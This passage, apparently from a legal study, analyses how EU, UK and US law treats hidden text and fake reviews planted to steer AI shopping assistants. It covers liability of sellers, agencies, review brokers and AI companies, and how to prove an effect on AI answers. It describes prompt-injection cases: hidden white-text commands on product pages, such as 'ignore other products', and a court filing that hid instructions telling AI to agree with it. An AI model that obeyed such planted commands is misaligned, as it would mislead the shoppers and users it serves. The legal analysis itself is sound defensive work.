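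Visys, the Polish government and the European Commission argued that using the metatags wasn't advertising. The Belgian and Italian governments sided with BEST, and so did the Court. The directives define advertising as a representation "in any form" that a business makes to promote its goods or services. The Court reasoned that the metatags influenced the search results, so people who searched for BEST saw a link to Visys, which suggested to them that the site was related to their search. It didn't matter that the metatags were invisible and addressed to the search engine, because the definition includes indirect representations, particularly those that can influence consumers' economic behaviour.

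Practice D works in much the same way. The company addresses the line to software, the software changes its answer, and the answer suggests to the shopper that the purifier fits the request. After BEST v Visys, the company can't easily argue that its line is outside advertising law just because no person reads it.

The Court of Justice decided only that the metatags were advertising. It left the Belgian courts to decide whether they were misleading or an improper comparison, so the judgment doesn't prove that the line is unlawful. The court was also interpreting directives designed to protect businesses from each other. The consumer directive has a separate definition, but it is wider, so the reasoning should carry over.

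The content of the hidden text is a more difficult difference. Visys's metatags were names, and the Court found that they made a representation by suggesting that its site was related to those names. "Choose this purifier" suggests nothing until an assistant turns it into a recommendation. The company could also cite the Court's holding that merely registering the domain name bestlasersorter.com was not advertising, because registration doesn't necessarily let consumers become aware of the name and so can't influence their choice. A hidden line that every assistant ignores is similar, but one that changes recommendations has the influence on consumers that registration lacked.

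### US trademark cases on metatags

US courts dealt with metatags earlier, under trademark law. In Brookfield Communications v. West Coast Entertainment (1999), a video rental chain wanted to use "MovieBuff", the name of Brookfield's film database, in its website's metatags. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit accepted that people who arrived at the chain's site would know whose site it was. But the chain would still gain by diverting people who had been looking for Brookfield, an effect lawyers call "initial interest confusion". The court compared this with a video shop that puts up a motorway sign giving its own exit as the one for a rival's shop. Drivers who can't find the rival may settle for the shop they see.

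The same court later retreated from this reasoning. In Playboy v. Welles (2002), it allowed a former Playboy model to use the magazine's trademarks in her metatags because they accurately described her. In Network Automation v. Advanced Systems Concepts (2011), a case about search advertising, it required a likelihood of confusion, not just diversion. In Multi Time Machine v. Amazon (2015), Amazon showed other brands to people searching for a watch it didn't sell. The court found confusion unlikely because Amazon had clearly labelled each watch with its maker's name. Google confirmed in 2009 that it didn't use keyword metatags to rank pages.

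These later cases help the purifier company less than they may seem to. The court became more tolerant because people could see a labelled list of results and choose for themselves. Someone who receives a single recommendation has fewer clues, and someone whose agent has already bought the purifier has none. Trademark law would be a poor basis for challenging practice D anyway, because the hidden line doesn't use anyone else's brand name.

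### Whose decision the hidden text distorts

Under Article 5 of the EU directive, an authority must show that a practice is likely to materially distort the behaviour of the average consumer "whom it reaches or to whom it is addressed". Because the company addressed its line to software, the authority would argue that the line reaches consumers indirectly, as the metatags did in BEST v Visys.

The argument is fairly strong if the shopper approves the purchase, because the shopper still decides what to buy, but from a shortlist the company has manipulated. The Court of Justice has also interpreted "transactional decision" broadly. In Trento Sviluppo, another 2013 case, it held that the term includes decisions directly related to a purchase, such as entering a shop. Opening a link that an assistant recommends is presumably such a decision too.

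Busch distinguishes purchases that a person reviews and confirms from those that an agent makes by itself within set limits. In the second case, the shopper's only decision may have been to tell the agent, perhaps weeks earlier, to buy a quiet purifier for up to €200, and the hidden line didn't influence that decision.

One way an authority could respond is to attribute the agent's choice to the shopper. A shop that wants to hold the shopper to the contract has to treat the agent's order as the shopper's own, so it would be odd if the order stopped counting as the shopper's decision when a regulator investigated. CMS also suggests that giving information to a personal agent may count as giving it to the consumer, which would support this approach. But neither the directive nor any court has settled the point, and contract law can bind someone to a choice without treating them as having made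 it.

Alternatively, the authority could rely on the shopper's later decision to keep the purifier. The definition of a transactional decision includes keeping a product and exercising a right under the contract. A shopper who could return the purifier keeps it because they trust that the agent compared the alternatives. This argument avoids the debate about whether software decides for people, but the authority would have to show that the average shopper would otherwise have returned the purifier. That could be hard to show, because many people would keep a decent purifier to avoid repacking it.

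### Choosing between the EU tests

Hidden false data fits Article 6, on misleading actions, because that article expressly covers false information about a product's characteristics. A false figure for a product's noise level is a standard example, whether the shopper reads it on the box or hears it from an AI assistant.

A bare instruction fits better under the general clause in Article 5, because that clause doesn't require a false or deceptive statement. The authority must show distortion and also that the company fell short of professional diligence, which the directive ties to honest market practice and good faith. The lack of diligence should be easier to show. Google's spam policies have long prohibited hidden text meant to manipulate its search results, so the company can hardly claim that it didn't know the practice was dubious. Proving that many competitors do the same wouldn't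 help, because a common practice can still be dishonest.

Diligence also separates practice D from ordinary optimisation. A seller who supplies an accurate product feed, or rewrites a page so that assistants can quote it, gives the software better information, while the purifier company tries to make the information irrelevant.

The ban on aggressive practices is less promising, even though a command sounds more like pressure than persuasion. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) quotes the directive's requirement that the practice significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice. The impairment must also come from harassment, coercion or undue influence. The company puts no pressure on the shopper, who doesn't know the line exists.

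Busch also doubts that Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which bans dark patterns (interface designs that manipulate users), will still serve its purpose when agents make purchases. A more basic limit is that Article 25 applies only to online platforms, and a company's own product page is not normally one.

UK law has similar tests, with one difference that makes hidden text easier to challenge. According to Lewis Silkin, the DMCC Act does not expect the average consumer to know information that a trader conceals, even if they could have learned it elsewhere. The company therefore couldn't argue that an observant shopper would have found the white text by selecting the whole page.

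### The average consumer and the average agent

Busch questions whether rules designed to protect people from having their biases exploited will still work when people delegate purchases to agents. It is also unclear whether the average consumer test can still be about a person, or whether the law needs a counterpart for software, an average agent that is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. Lawyers in the US have a similar doubt. Ceren Canal Aruoba, quoted by Bloomberg Law, says the fundamental question is "is the reasonable consumer still the decision maker?"

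A test based on the average agent has some appeal because software and people have different weaknesses. Busch expects agents to be immune to "confirm shaming", where the button for declining an offer makes the customer feel guilty, and perhaps more resistant to countdown timers and nagging. But the line "ignore other products" may persuade an agent even though it wouldn't persuade any person. A test based on human psychology could therefore prohibit tricks that don't work on agents and miss some that do.

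The average agent is hard to define. Busch notes that research on whether language models share human decision biases is inconclusive, and the experiments on product recommendations found large differences between models and even between versions of one model. The same model may also be cautious if its developer's hidden settings tell it to distrust sellers, or careless if its user asks it to find something fast.

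Suppose the hidden line works on two of the five most popular assistants. A court that simply counted assistants would find that the average agent resists the line, so the company would escape liability, although millions of people may use the two vulnerable assistants. Weighting the assistants by number of users might reverse the result, but the court would then need market data as well as technical tests. Either result could change when an assistant is updated.

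A standard of circumspection for agents would also create a bad incentive. If the legal benchmark were a competent agent that ignores hidden commands, a seller could defend itself by blaming the shopper's cheap or outdated assistant, and people with the worst software would get the least protection.

Keeping the person as the benchmark avoids most of these problems. The test would be whether an average consumer who relies on an assistant is likely to make a different decision because of the hidden line. Even an observant and circumspect consumer would not see white text on a page they never open. How assistants respond to the line would then be evidence of its effect on people.

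The Court of Justice's 2024 Compass Banca ruling supports a realistic view of the average consumer. An Italian bank offered personal loans together with unrelated insurance, in a way that could make customers believe they needed the insurance to get the loan. As Lewis Silkin explains, the Court accepted that an average consumer can be affected by cognitive bias, in this case the tendency to change preferences depending on how an offer is framed. But the authority must establish that the bias is likely to affect a reasonably well-informed and careful person enough to materially distort their behaviour. The Court also held that offering the two products together was not in itself an aggressive practice, though such framing could be misleading.

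The Compass Banca ruling concerns people's biases, so it doesn't make a language model's susceptibility to commands a cognitive bias of the consumer. It is more useful for addressing people's tendency to trust a confident recommendation from a machine. If surveys showed that careful people regularly accept an assistant's first choice without checking it, an authority could cite the ruling to answer the company's claim that a circumspect shopper would have compared prices.

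The US rule on a significant minority of consumers and the EU rule on targeted groups may also let a regulator focus on the users of one assistant. A hidden line that begins with one assistant's name arguably targets that assistant's users. The regulator would then need to test only that assistant, and it would be no defence that all the others resisted the line.

The European Law Institute's model rule would protect the agent's ability to function, without asking whether an average consumer was misled.

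### False statements to machines

English criminal law has already dealt with the objection that nobody can deceive a machine. The older deception offences generally required the fraudster to have misled a human, which caused problems once people could give false details to a payment machine. Under section 2 of the Fraud Act 2006, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation, intending to make a gain or cause a loss. Section 2(5) provides that a representation may count as made if someone submits it to "any system or device designed to receive, convey or respond to communications", with or without human intervention.

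The prosecution doesn't have to prove that the representation deceived anyone. If the purifier company dishonestly sent a chatbot a product feed with an invented rating, it could commit the offence even if the chatbot rejected the feed. Hidden text on the company's own website is less clear, because a court would have to decide whether leaving text for software that visits the page amounts to submitting it. The section doesn't cover a bare instruction such as "choose this purifier", because it represents no fact. A message that falsely claims to come from the assistant's operator would be more likely to count as a representation.

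The DMCC Act's general tests have no equivalent of section 2(5) of the Fraud Act. The company could argue that Parliament knew how to include representations to machines and chose not to in consumer law. The CMA could reply that the Fraud Act needed the clause because its offence depends on a representation, while the consumer tests concern the effect of a commercial practice on people. The CMA's argument seems better when a recommendation reaches a shopper, but it doesn't help with a failed attempt.

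A US court has punished a failed attempt to manipulate AI, though under very different rules from those on reviews and advertising. Matthew Elliott, who represented himself in a Connecticut lawsuit against a bariatric surgery group, hid tiny white text in a court filing that told any AI model to produce output agreeing with the filing. Berman (2026) reports in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* that the judge did not use AI to review filings, so the text had no effect on any ruling. The judge sanctioned Elliott anyway, writing that "The wrong lies in the attempt". Elliott said he had been auditing the court's use of AI, but he continued to hide messages after a warning, and the judge did not believe him.

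The judge withdrew the litigant's permission to file electronically, so he must now file on paper. The law firm Alston & Bird says this appears to be the first US sanction of a litigant for trying to undermine an AI tool used by a court. The judge also cited a Brazilian case from May 2026. According to Bush and Gray, the tribunal in that case fined two lawyers 10% of the claim for hidden instructions aimed at its AI system.

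The Elliott decision is not a precedent for consumer law. People who file documents in court owe the court honesty, and the judge relied on that duty and on his power to protect the court's proceedings. The purifier company owes no similar duty to a chatbot, and a consumer regulator has to show a likely effect on people. The judge's reasoning about concealment applies more readily. He pointed out that Elliott could have addressed any AI system in plain, visible words, and he treated the decision to hide the message as evidence of a malicious purpose. The purifier company could likewise have written openly that its model suits small bedrooms.

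Bush and Gray add that instructions hidden by competitors or customers may support claims for fraud, unfair competition or unauthorised computer access. An unauthorised access claim would be difficult against the purifier company, because the assistant came to the company's page and the company didn't break into the assistant's systems. Unfair competition would be a more natural claim for a rival purifier maker that lost recommendations, and the rival would have much more reason to sue than a shopper who overpaid by $25.

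## Liability of sellers, marketing agencies and review brokers

The purifier company may pay a marketing agency to get its model into chatbot answers, the agency may order the 400 reviews from a broker, and the broker may pay other people to write them. All of them can be liable for the same fake review. In the US, the seller is usually the easiest to hold liable, because a deception case under Section 5 doesn't require proof that the seller knew a claim was false. The FTC generally has to show that an agency or an executive had some knowledge of the deception before it can hold them liable. Competitors and buyers can sue too, but they must prove that the planted content caused them a loss, which is difficult when a chatbot answers the same question differently each time.

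### The seller

A seller who makes a false claim is liable even if they believe it. The Second Circuit, a US federal appeals court, confirmed this in *FTC v. LeadClick Media, LLC* (2016), a case about disguised advertising. The buyer loses the same money whether or not the seller believed the claim, and the usual remedy, an order to stop, protects future buyers in both cases. The EU directive likewise requires that courts and authorities be able to stop an unfair practice without proof of intention or negligence.

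Under the Consumer Review Rule, a seller is liable for fake content written by others only if it knew or should have known the content was fake. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) suggests warning signs such as reviewers who aren't customers, vague or odd wording, and many reviews arriving at once. An agency's promise of fifty enthusiastic posts from real owners by Friday should also worry the seller, because nobody can guarantee what real owners will say.

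Hiring an independent contractor doesn't remove the seller's responsibility. The Second Circuit relied on a 2014 case against IAB Marketing Associates, which sold memberships through outside telemarketers. The telemarketers told people that a membership was equivalent to major medical insurance. IAB knew this and could have stopped them. Another appeals court found "no merit" in IAB's argument that the contractors alone were liable.

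The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 255.1 General considerations* advises sellers to instruct and monitor their endorsers and correct violations. These steps reduce the risk of an FTC case but don't eliminate it. The seller can be liable even if the endorser isn't. In one example, a drug company shows a dermatologist a favourable study of an acne treatment but withholds a larger, better one that found no significant benefit. The dermatologist calls the treatment "clinically proven". The company is liable, but the dermatologist had no reason to know that the claim was deceptive.

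Sellers can also face liability for fake reviews by their employees. In the TruHeight case, the FTC alleged that employees of a supplement maker posted fake reviews and that the company used fake profiles to praise itself on its own social media pages, according to National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026). If a company replied that one employee acted alone, the FTC would examine what the company knew and whether it ignored warning signs.

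The purifier company can't blame its AI tools either. If a chatbot drafts its product page and invents a laboratory test, the company makes that claim to shoppers when it publishes the page. The case is harder when the company tells an AI marketing agent to "improve our rating" and the agent opens 30 accounts and posts 30 reviews. The rule bans businesses from writing or creating fake reviews and doesn't require knowledge. The company could argue that the software created them, but the FTC has rejected a similar excuse about people, saying that a business that pays someone to transcribe a fake review has created it. The same reasoning should cover software, though no court appears to have decided the point. A civil penalty would still require proof of knowledge, so the company's instructions to the agent and the agent's activity logs would be important evidence.

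### Marketing agencies and the LeadClick case

LeadClick ran a network of affiliates, independent marketers who advertised its clients' products for a commission. In 2010 LeanSpa, which sold weight-loss and "colon cleanse" products, hired LeadClick and agreed to pay it a fee, typically $35 to $45, for each person an affiliate referred who signed up for a free trial. LeadClick paid the affiliates 80% to 90% of what it charged.

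Some affiliates ran fake news sites. The articles showed a photograph of a supposed reporter and claimed that independent tests had proved the product worked. Invented consumers praised it in the comments. These sites closely resemble practice B, the purifier company's "best purifiers" site, except that they posed as journalism.

LeadClick argued that it wasn't liable because it had not created the sites. The Second Circuit disagreed. It held that a company is liable for a deceptive scheme if it knows of the deception and either takes part directly or has authority to control it. LeadClick met both alternatives:

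- **Knowledge.** An employee's "scouting report" of possible affiliates for LeanSpa consisted entirely of names like ConsumerNews24.com.
- **Participation.** Employees recruited affiliates with fake news sites and edited their content. One advised an affiliate that losing 10 to 12 pounds in four weeks would sound more realistic than losing more. LeadClick also bought advertising space on real news sites and resold it to promote the fake ones.
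- **Control.** Affiliates had to submit their pages for approval, and LeadClick could have rejected the fake news sites.

The FTC described the LeadClick decision as the first by an appeals court to hold the operator of an affiliate network liable for other marketers' deception. The judgment against LeadClick was for $11.9 million, everything LeanSpa had paid it, with no deduction for the affiliates' share. After the Supreme Court's AMG Capital decision in 2021, the FTC probably couldn't obtain that money in the same way, but the test for liability still applies in the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

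The court also denied LeadClick Section 230 protection because the company had helped develop the deceptive content. Goldman, in *Does the FTC Get a Free Pass From Section 230?*, feared that the ruling would exempt consumer protection agencies from the statute.

The LeadClick test fits generative engine optimisation firms well. An agency that writes the "best purifiers" site and knows who owns it participates directly in the deception. If it pays freelancers for secret forum posts and approves their drafts, it also has authority to control them. An agency that only makes the noise figures on the company's product page easier for chatbots to quote isn't liable if the client later adds hidden commands without telling it. An agency that sees hidden commands in white text while updating the page and carries on falls between these cases. Its silence may not be participation, but if it manages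 the page, it probably has authority to remove the text.

The FTC can also pursue an agency on other grounds. An agency that writes or sells fake reviews breaks the Consumer Review Rule even if it does not know they are fake. Under the Endorsement Guides, an agency may be liable if it hires and directs endorsers who hide their payment, as an agency that organises practice C does.

Companies that only sell optimisation software are harder to hold liable. The Second Circuit did not decide whether the FTC Act covers those who merely aid someone else's deception. The FTC could argue that a vendor supplied the means of deception, but Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* interprets the order that ended the Rytr case as limiting that theory. A program that reports how often chatbots mention a brand has an obvious honest use. The FTC would have a much stronger case against a vendor that advertises hidden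 commands as a way to make AI assistants choose its customers' products, because the sales pitch shows that the vendor knows what customers will do with them.

EU law is simpler because anyone acting on a trader's behalf also counts as a trader, so a national authority can proceed against the agency for an unfair practice it carries out for the purifier company. The UK ban on services that facilitate fake or secretly paid reviews goes further, because the CMA wouldn't have to prove that the agency controlled the reviewers or knew the reviews were fake.

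### Review brokers

Brokers that sell fake reviews also break the Consumer Review Rule, even if they don't write the reviews themselves, but public cases against brokers are rare. The main US example in the FTC's record is Jonathan Martinez, who supplied fake reviews to Roomster.

Amazon has sued brokers far more often. It filed its first case in 2015 and took legal action against more than 150 people and businesses over review abuse in 2023, according to Amazon (2024). One complaint targeted over 11,000 Facebook groups that allegedly arranged refunds for reviewers, as Advertising Law Updates' *Amazon Sues Thousands of Sellers of Fake Reviews (Again)* reports. The table lists results announced by Amazon or its law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025, 2026).

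| Defendant | What it sold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Auction Sentinel | Fake five-star feedback about sellers | Surrender of profits and transfer of its domain, 2024 |
| Operators of more than 75 sites | Fake praise, fake complaints about rivals, fraudulent seller accounts | Transfer of the domains to Amazon, 2025 |
| A broker sued jointly with the Better Business Bureau | Fake reviews on Amazon and on the Bureau's site | Permanent injunction, monetary relief, legal fees and transfer of domains, June 2026 |
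| An Italian broker | Fake reviews | Closure of its website |

Amazon and the Bureau took nearly two years to win the joint suit they filed in July 2024, while a broker can open a new website in an afternoon. Osborne notes that brokers keep improving their methods of avoiding detection and that many operate outside the country whose shoppers they mislead. The lawsuits still raise brokers' costs, and a broker's customer list could lead regulators to the sellers. But Amazon chooses which brokers to sue, and it has less reason to pursue one that sells only forum posts for chatbots to find.

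### Reviewers and executives

The Consumer Review Rule covers people who write reviews for a living. According to the FTC, an ordinary customer who takes $20 for a five-star review doesn't break the rule, even if the review is false.

Under the wider Endorsement Guides, an endorser may be liable for making a claim they know or should know is deceptive, for pretending to have used a product, or for hiding payment. In one example, a company pays an influencer to try a body lotion, and she tells her followers that it cures eczema. She is liable because she went beyond her own experience without a reasonable basis for the claim. A purifier owner who hides that they were paid for a forum post could be liable under Section 5, but the FTC has little reason to pursue someone who earned $20 when it can pursue the company that paid hundreds of people.

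The EU and UK bans apply to traders. A customer who sells one review probably isn't a trader, but a person who regularly writes reviews for money may well be.

Executives face a greater risk of personal liability. Under a test from FTC v. Amy Travel Service (1989), individuals are liable for their company's deception if they knew of it and either took part or had authority to control it. The Second Circuit adapted this test for LeadClick. A chief executive who approves the agency's invoice for "customer posts" and sees the drafts would meet the test. Owning shares or holding a title wouldn't be enough without knowledge of the deception.

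The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgments, and Other Relief* (2026) alleges that Premium Home Service invented thousands of local repair businesses, including one at the address of a doughnut shop, and took tens of millions of dollars from customers. It also alleges that the owner, Yosef Bernath, devised the scheme, controlled the bank accounts and posted fake reviews with his family. Although these are only allegations, they show why the owner of a small company can't easily avoid responsibility for its reviews.

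### Claims by competitors, buyers and consumer groups

Private parties can't sue under the Consumer Review Rule, so a rival purifier maker in the US would normally sue under the Lanham Act. In Lexmark v. Static Control (2014), the Supreme Court required a business suing for false advertising to show harm to its sales or reputation directly caused by the deception. Deceived buyers can't sue under the Act because it protects commercial interests.

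Buyers have to rely on state law. National Law Review reports class actions in Florida, California and Illinois over some of the conduct the federal rule bans. These laws generally require the buyer to connect the deception to a loss. In Shannon v. Boise Cascade (2004), homeowners sued over house siding advertisements they had never seen. The Illinois Supreme Court held that they had to show the advertising had deceived them in some way. A shopper who reads a chatbot's answer could argue that the purifier company deceived them through the chatbot. A shopper whose AI agent bought the purifier without showing them anything would have a weaker argument.

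Most buyers lose too little to sue alone. Dickinson gives the high cost of litigation as one reason for public enforcement. A class action spreads the cost, but class members must have enough in common. Everyone who visits a product page sees the same inflated star average, but two chatbot users may receive different recommendations, so the purifier company would argue that the court must examine each conversation separately.

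EU law gives competitors and consumer organisations a larger role. The UCPD requires member states to let people and organisations with a legitimate interest, including competitors, challenge unfair practices in court or before an authority. Under a 2020 directive on representative actions, approved consumer bodies can seek an order to stop a practice without proving that any consumer lost money. These bodies can also seek compensation for groups of consumers, and individuals can seek it for themselves, but both must prove harm under national law. A consumer group that only wants the fake comparison site taken down therefore has a much easier case than one that wants refunds.

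### Evidence of an effect on AI answers

A rival or a buyer who wants compensation must show that the planted content changed an outcome, whereas the FTC need only show that it was likely to mislead. In the LeadClick case, tracking software recorded which affiliate had sent each customer to LeanSpa. An FTC investigator found 24 identifiable affiliate sites that had each sent at least 1,000 people through the network, and all were fake news sites. No such record exists if a chatbot combines ten pages into one recommendation and the user then goes directly to a shop, so a claimant has to piece together the connection from several sources.

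| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Payment records and messages | Who ordered the content, and why | Brokers may use false names and encrypted messages |
| Page histories | What a page said on a particular date | Archives miss pages and may not save hidden text |
| Crawler logs | That an AI company's software fetched the page before the answer | The software may have ignored what it fetched |
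| The shopper's saved conversation | What the assistant recommended and cited | A cited page may not have affected the recommendation |
| Repeated test queries | How much the content changes the answers | The assistant may have changed since the purchase |

Payment records matter because a fake positive review doesn't show who paid for it. During the rulemaking, someone warned the FTC that a business could plant fake reviews to frame a competitor, and the agency accepted that this was possible. A seller's customer records can also be useful evidence. The complaint against Premium Home Service alleges that its database contained no "Rory Kendall" or "Betty Curtis", two supposed customers whose profile pictures showed other people.

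Crawler logs are a web server's records of the programs that visited a site. A rival suing the purifier company would normally need a court order to get them. If the company deleted its hidden text on 3 June and the AI company's crawler first visited on 5 June, the text on that page can't have influenced an answer through that crawler. It could have if the crawler had visited on 1 June. The claimant should also check that the visit came from one of the AI company's published internet addresses, because any program can use a well-known crawler's name.

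For a fair comparison of test queries, the tester should keep the questions, the assistant and the other pages the same and change only the planted content. A rival usually can't remove the purifier company's page from the live web, so its expert may have to give the model saved copies of the search results. This makes the comparison easier to control but leaves out parts of the consumer app. Alternatively, the expert could test the app before and after the company removes the page, and also ask about an unrelated product to detect other changes in the assistant.

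Suppose an expert for the rival asks an AI assistant 20 typical questions about bedroom purifiers. The expert asks each question 50 times with the fake comparison site among the search results and 50 times without it. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Maker of the top recommendation | Without the fake site | With the fake site |
|---|---|---|
| Purifier company | 120 of 1,000 | 360 of 1,000 |
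| Rival | 450 of 1,000 | 330 of 1,000 |
| Other makers | 430 of 1,000 | 310 of 1,000 |

The fake site raises the company's share by 24 percentage points, from 12% to 36%. If the runs are independent, the margin of error is about 3.6 points either way, but it is probably somewhat larger because 50 answers to one question resemble each other. A regulator could rely on this result alone, since the site clearly tends to change what shoppers see.

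A buyer who followed the assistant's recommendation needs one more step. At most 120 of the 360 recommendations would have occurred without the site, so the site caused at least 240 of them:

(360 − 120) / 360 = 67%.

US civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely than not, so 67% would support the buyer's case. If the company had already received 200 recommendations without the site, the figure would be 160 of 360, or 44%, and the buyer would need other evidence. The planted content has to more than double the recommendation rate before the figure exceeds 50%. US courts have considered the same arithmetic in cases about toxic chemicals, and they don't always accept statistics without evidence about the individual. A saved answer that repeats an invented test from the fake site would help the buyer considerably.

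The rival needs to estimate lost sales. Suppose 3,000 people bought the company's purifier after the assistant recommended it. If shoppers are equally likely to buy whichever model comes first, the site produced two thirds of those sales, or 2,000. Half of the extra recommendations (120 of 240) would otherwise have gone to the rival, so the rival lost about 1,000 sales. At a profit of $40 each, its loss is $40,000.

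The purifier company's lawyers would challenge the assumptions, particularly the 20 questions and the number of sales that followed a recommendation. The purifier company might know that number only roughly, but the AI company may have the conversations that would settle it. The rival should ask for those records early, before the AI company deletes them or retires the model. With $40,000 at stake, the rival might spend more on lawyers and experts than it could recover, though the suit could still be worthwhile if it mainly wants a court to order the site offline.

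## Liability of review platforms and AI companies

The purifier company, its marketing agency and its review broker deceive buyers on purpose. The shop that displays the 400 fake reviews and the AI company whose chatbot repeats them usually don't, so their liability depends on how much care they owe to the people who rely on them. A company that only displays other people's reviews has strong protection from liability in the US and weaker protection in the EU. That protection weakens when the company's software writes new text, chooses products or spends a user's money. No court in the US, the EU or the UK appears to have decided whether an AI company must compensate a shopper because a seller's planted content misled its system. The closest rulings concern defamation and fraudulent advertisements.

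### Five roles

One company can have several roles. Amazon, for example, displays reviews, summarises them, recommends products and can place an order when a price drops. A court would look at the function that misled the shopper.

| Role | What misleads the shopper | Whose statement it is | Care owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting reviews | A fake review on the purifier's listing | The reviewer's | Little in the US; honesty about checks in the EU; reasonable steps against fakes in the UK |
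| Summarising reviews | "Most customers notice less pollen" | Probably the summariser's | Unsettled in the US and EU; reasonable steps against fakes in the UK |
| Recommending products | "The best match for your bedroom" | The recommender's | Honesty about how it chose, including any payment |
| Buying for a user | An order for the wrong purifier | Nobody's, because an order is an act | Following the user's instructions, with a level of skill that no court has defined |
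| Running a merchant's own chatbot | A false noise figure from the purifier company's chatbot | The merchant's | The same as for a claim by its staff |

### Section 230 and text written by AI

Section 230, a 1996 US statute, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A service loses this protection for content it helped create. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) contrasts early platforms, which showed posts in date order and worked much like carriers, with later ones whose algorithms determine who sees what.

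Under that distinction, a shop that displays the purifier's fake reviews is protected, and it usually remains protected if its software sorts or suggests reviews. In Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group (2019), a federal appeals court protected a social site's group recommendations and notifications because, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains, those features were content-neutral. Courts disagree about highly personalised feeds. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), one federal appeals court allowed claims against TikTok in 2024 over a feed that allegedly steered harmful content to a child, while a New York appeals court held in 2025 that recommendation algorithms remain protected.

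An AI summary goes further than a feed because the company's software writes it. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, said in 2023 that it "will not be a defense" when someone challenges content that ChatGPT created, according to Reason. *Can AI Libel You?*, by the law professors Volokh and Bambauer, takes the same view. Senator Josh Hawley tried to write this view into the statute in 2023, but Fortune (2025) reports that Senator Ted Cruz's objection blocked his bill.

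Baran, Kim and Halberstadter argue the opposite for AI tools that help advertisers write their ads. They consider such a tool as neutral as a sorting algorithm because it works the same way whether or not the advertiser is honest, and its output depends on what the advertiser types.

A federal judge in California rejected that argument in March 2026, in Bouck v. Meta. The plaintiffs had fallen for a share scam advertised on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that the scammers had used a Meta tool that could turn a promise of astronomical weekly returns into a series of ads with added text and images. The judge accepted that the scammers had inspired the language but wrote that it "is still the creation of Meta". On the same day he dismissed Suddeth v. Meta, a similar case in which the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had amplified the ads. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's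 *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) suggests that the dividing line may be between new text and text that a system copies word for word.

The Bouck plaintiffs still lost, because the judge held in June that a federal securities statute barred their claims if Meta had helped to write the false ads. That statute would not bar a shopper's claim over a purifier, which isn't a security. But the decision on Section 230 remains a preliminary ruling by one trial judge.

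If a chatbot quotes one of the fake purifier reviews word for word, Section 230 probably protects the AI company. If it writes that "owners report fewer allergy symptoms", the wording is new but the falsehood came from the paid reviewers. The company could argue that it added nothing unlawful, unlike Meta, whose tool allegedly generated some of the false statements itself. The company's position is weaker if the chatbot writes that most customers who mention pollen notice an improvement, because no reviewer made that claim. It is weakest for claims the model invents, such as the praise from technical communities that two models made up for a fictitious screen protector in Luo and Chen's experiment.

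Volokh's practical reason for denying the shield is that the victim of an AI system's libel would otherwise have nobody to sue. This reason applies fully when a chatbot invents a claim, but it is weaker when the chatbot accurately repeats a fake review, because the buyer can still sue the purifier company.

Section 230 does not cover a company's own promises. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026) criticises an April ruling in which the highest court in Massachusetts unanimously let the state pursue Meta for allegedly misleading consumers about Instagram's safety. An AI company that advertised "we remove fake reviews" but didn't would face the same kind of claim. A clause in a site's terms that forbids fake reviews is different. The judge in Bouck read Meta's rules against scams as duties on its users, not as a promise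 that users would see no scams.

Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) warns that generative features could lose the protection of both Section 230 and the First Amendment. AI companies might argue that if a text is too much their own for Section 230 to cover, it should count as their speech under the First Amendment. Even if it does, the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, though a court might not regard a recommendation that nobody paid for as commercial.

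### Defamation and injury cases

In two prominent defamation cases, AI companies defended their chatbots without relying on Section 230. In Walters v. OpenAI, ChatGPT had falsely linked a radio host to an embezzlement scheme. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. It found that no reasonable person could have taken the output as fact given ChatGPT's warnings, and that OpenAI's efforts to reduce such errors showed it had not been negligent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that OpenAI had no reason to risk a bad ruling on Section 230 when it could win on other grounds.

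Google was less successful against Robby Starbuck, an activist who alleges that its AI tools invented criminal convictions and sexual assault accusations against him. Google argued that he had not adequately alleged damage, publication to other people, or "actual malice" (knowledge that a statement is false or reckless disregard for whether it is). In July 2026, Judge Adams of Delaware refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). The judge did not have to decide whether an AI output can be defamatory, because Google had accepted that it can for the purposes of its motion.

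An AI company would cite Walters if a shopper sued over a bad recommendation. A company that advertises its assistant as a way to research products can't easily argue that nobody takes the answers as factual, so the finding on negligence would help it more. If it has good records of its efforts to keep out planted content, it can show that it was not careless.

Quinn Emanuel expects AI developers to face more risk from claims about how they designed their systems. In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), brought after a teenager's suicide, a federal court in Florida found it plausible that the defendants owed a duty of care because the risks of a humanlike chatbot were foreseeable. A shopper could similarly argue that an agent has a defective design if it follows instructions hidden on a product page. However, US courts are much less willing to award damages for carelessness when the only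 loss is financial, as with the purifier buyer, who may have lost $25.

### The EU's hosting shield

The EU's Digital Services Act protects companies from liability for other people's content that they store, if they don't know it is illegal and remove it promptly once they do. A marketplace is therefore not liable for displaying the purifier's fake reviews until it learns they are fake. It must still tell shoppers whether and how it checks reviews. The protection also doesn't cover consumer law claims against a marketplace that leads the average consumer to believe it is providing the information itself, as its AI summary could well do.

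Google tried to use the shield in the German case Connor reported. Two Munich publishers had found that searches for one company's name with the German word for "fraud scheme" produced AI overviews accusing them of luring customers into subscription traps. Some of the claims, including supposed links to other companies, did not appear in any of the pages the overview cited. According to PPC Land (2026), the court held on 28 May that Google could not be considered a passive host of text its own AI had generated.

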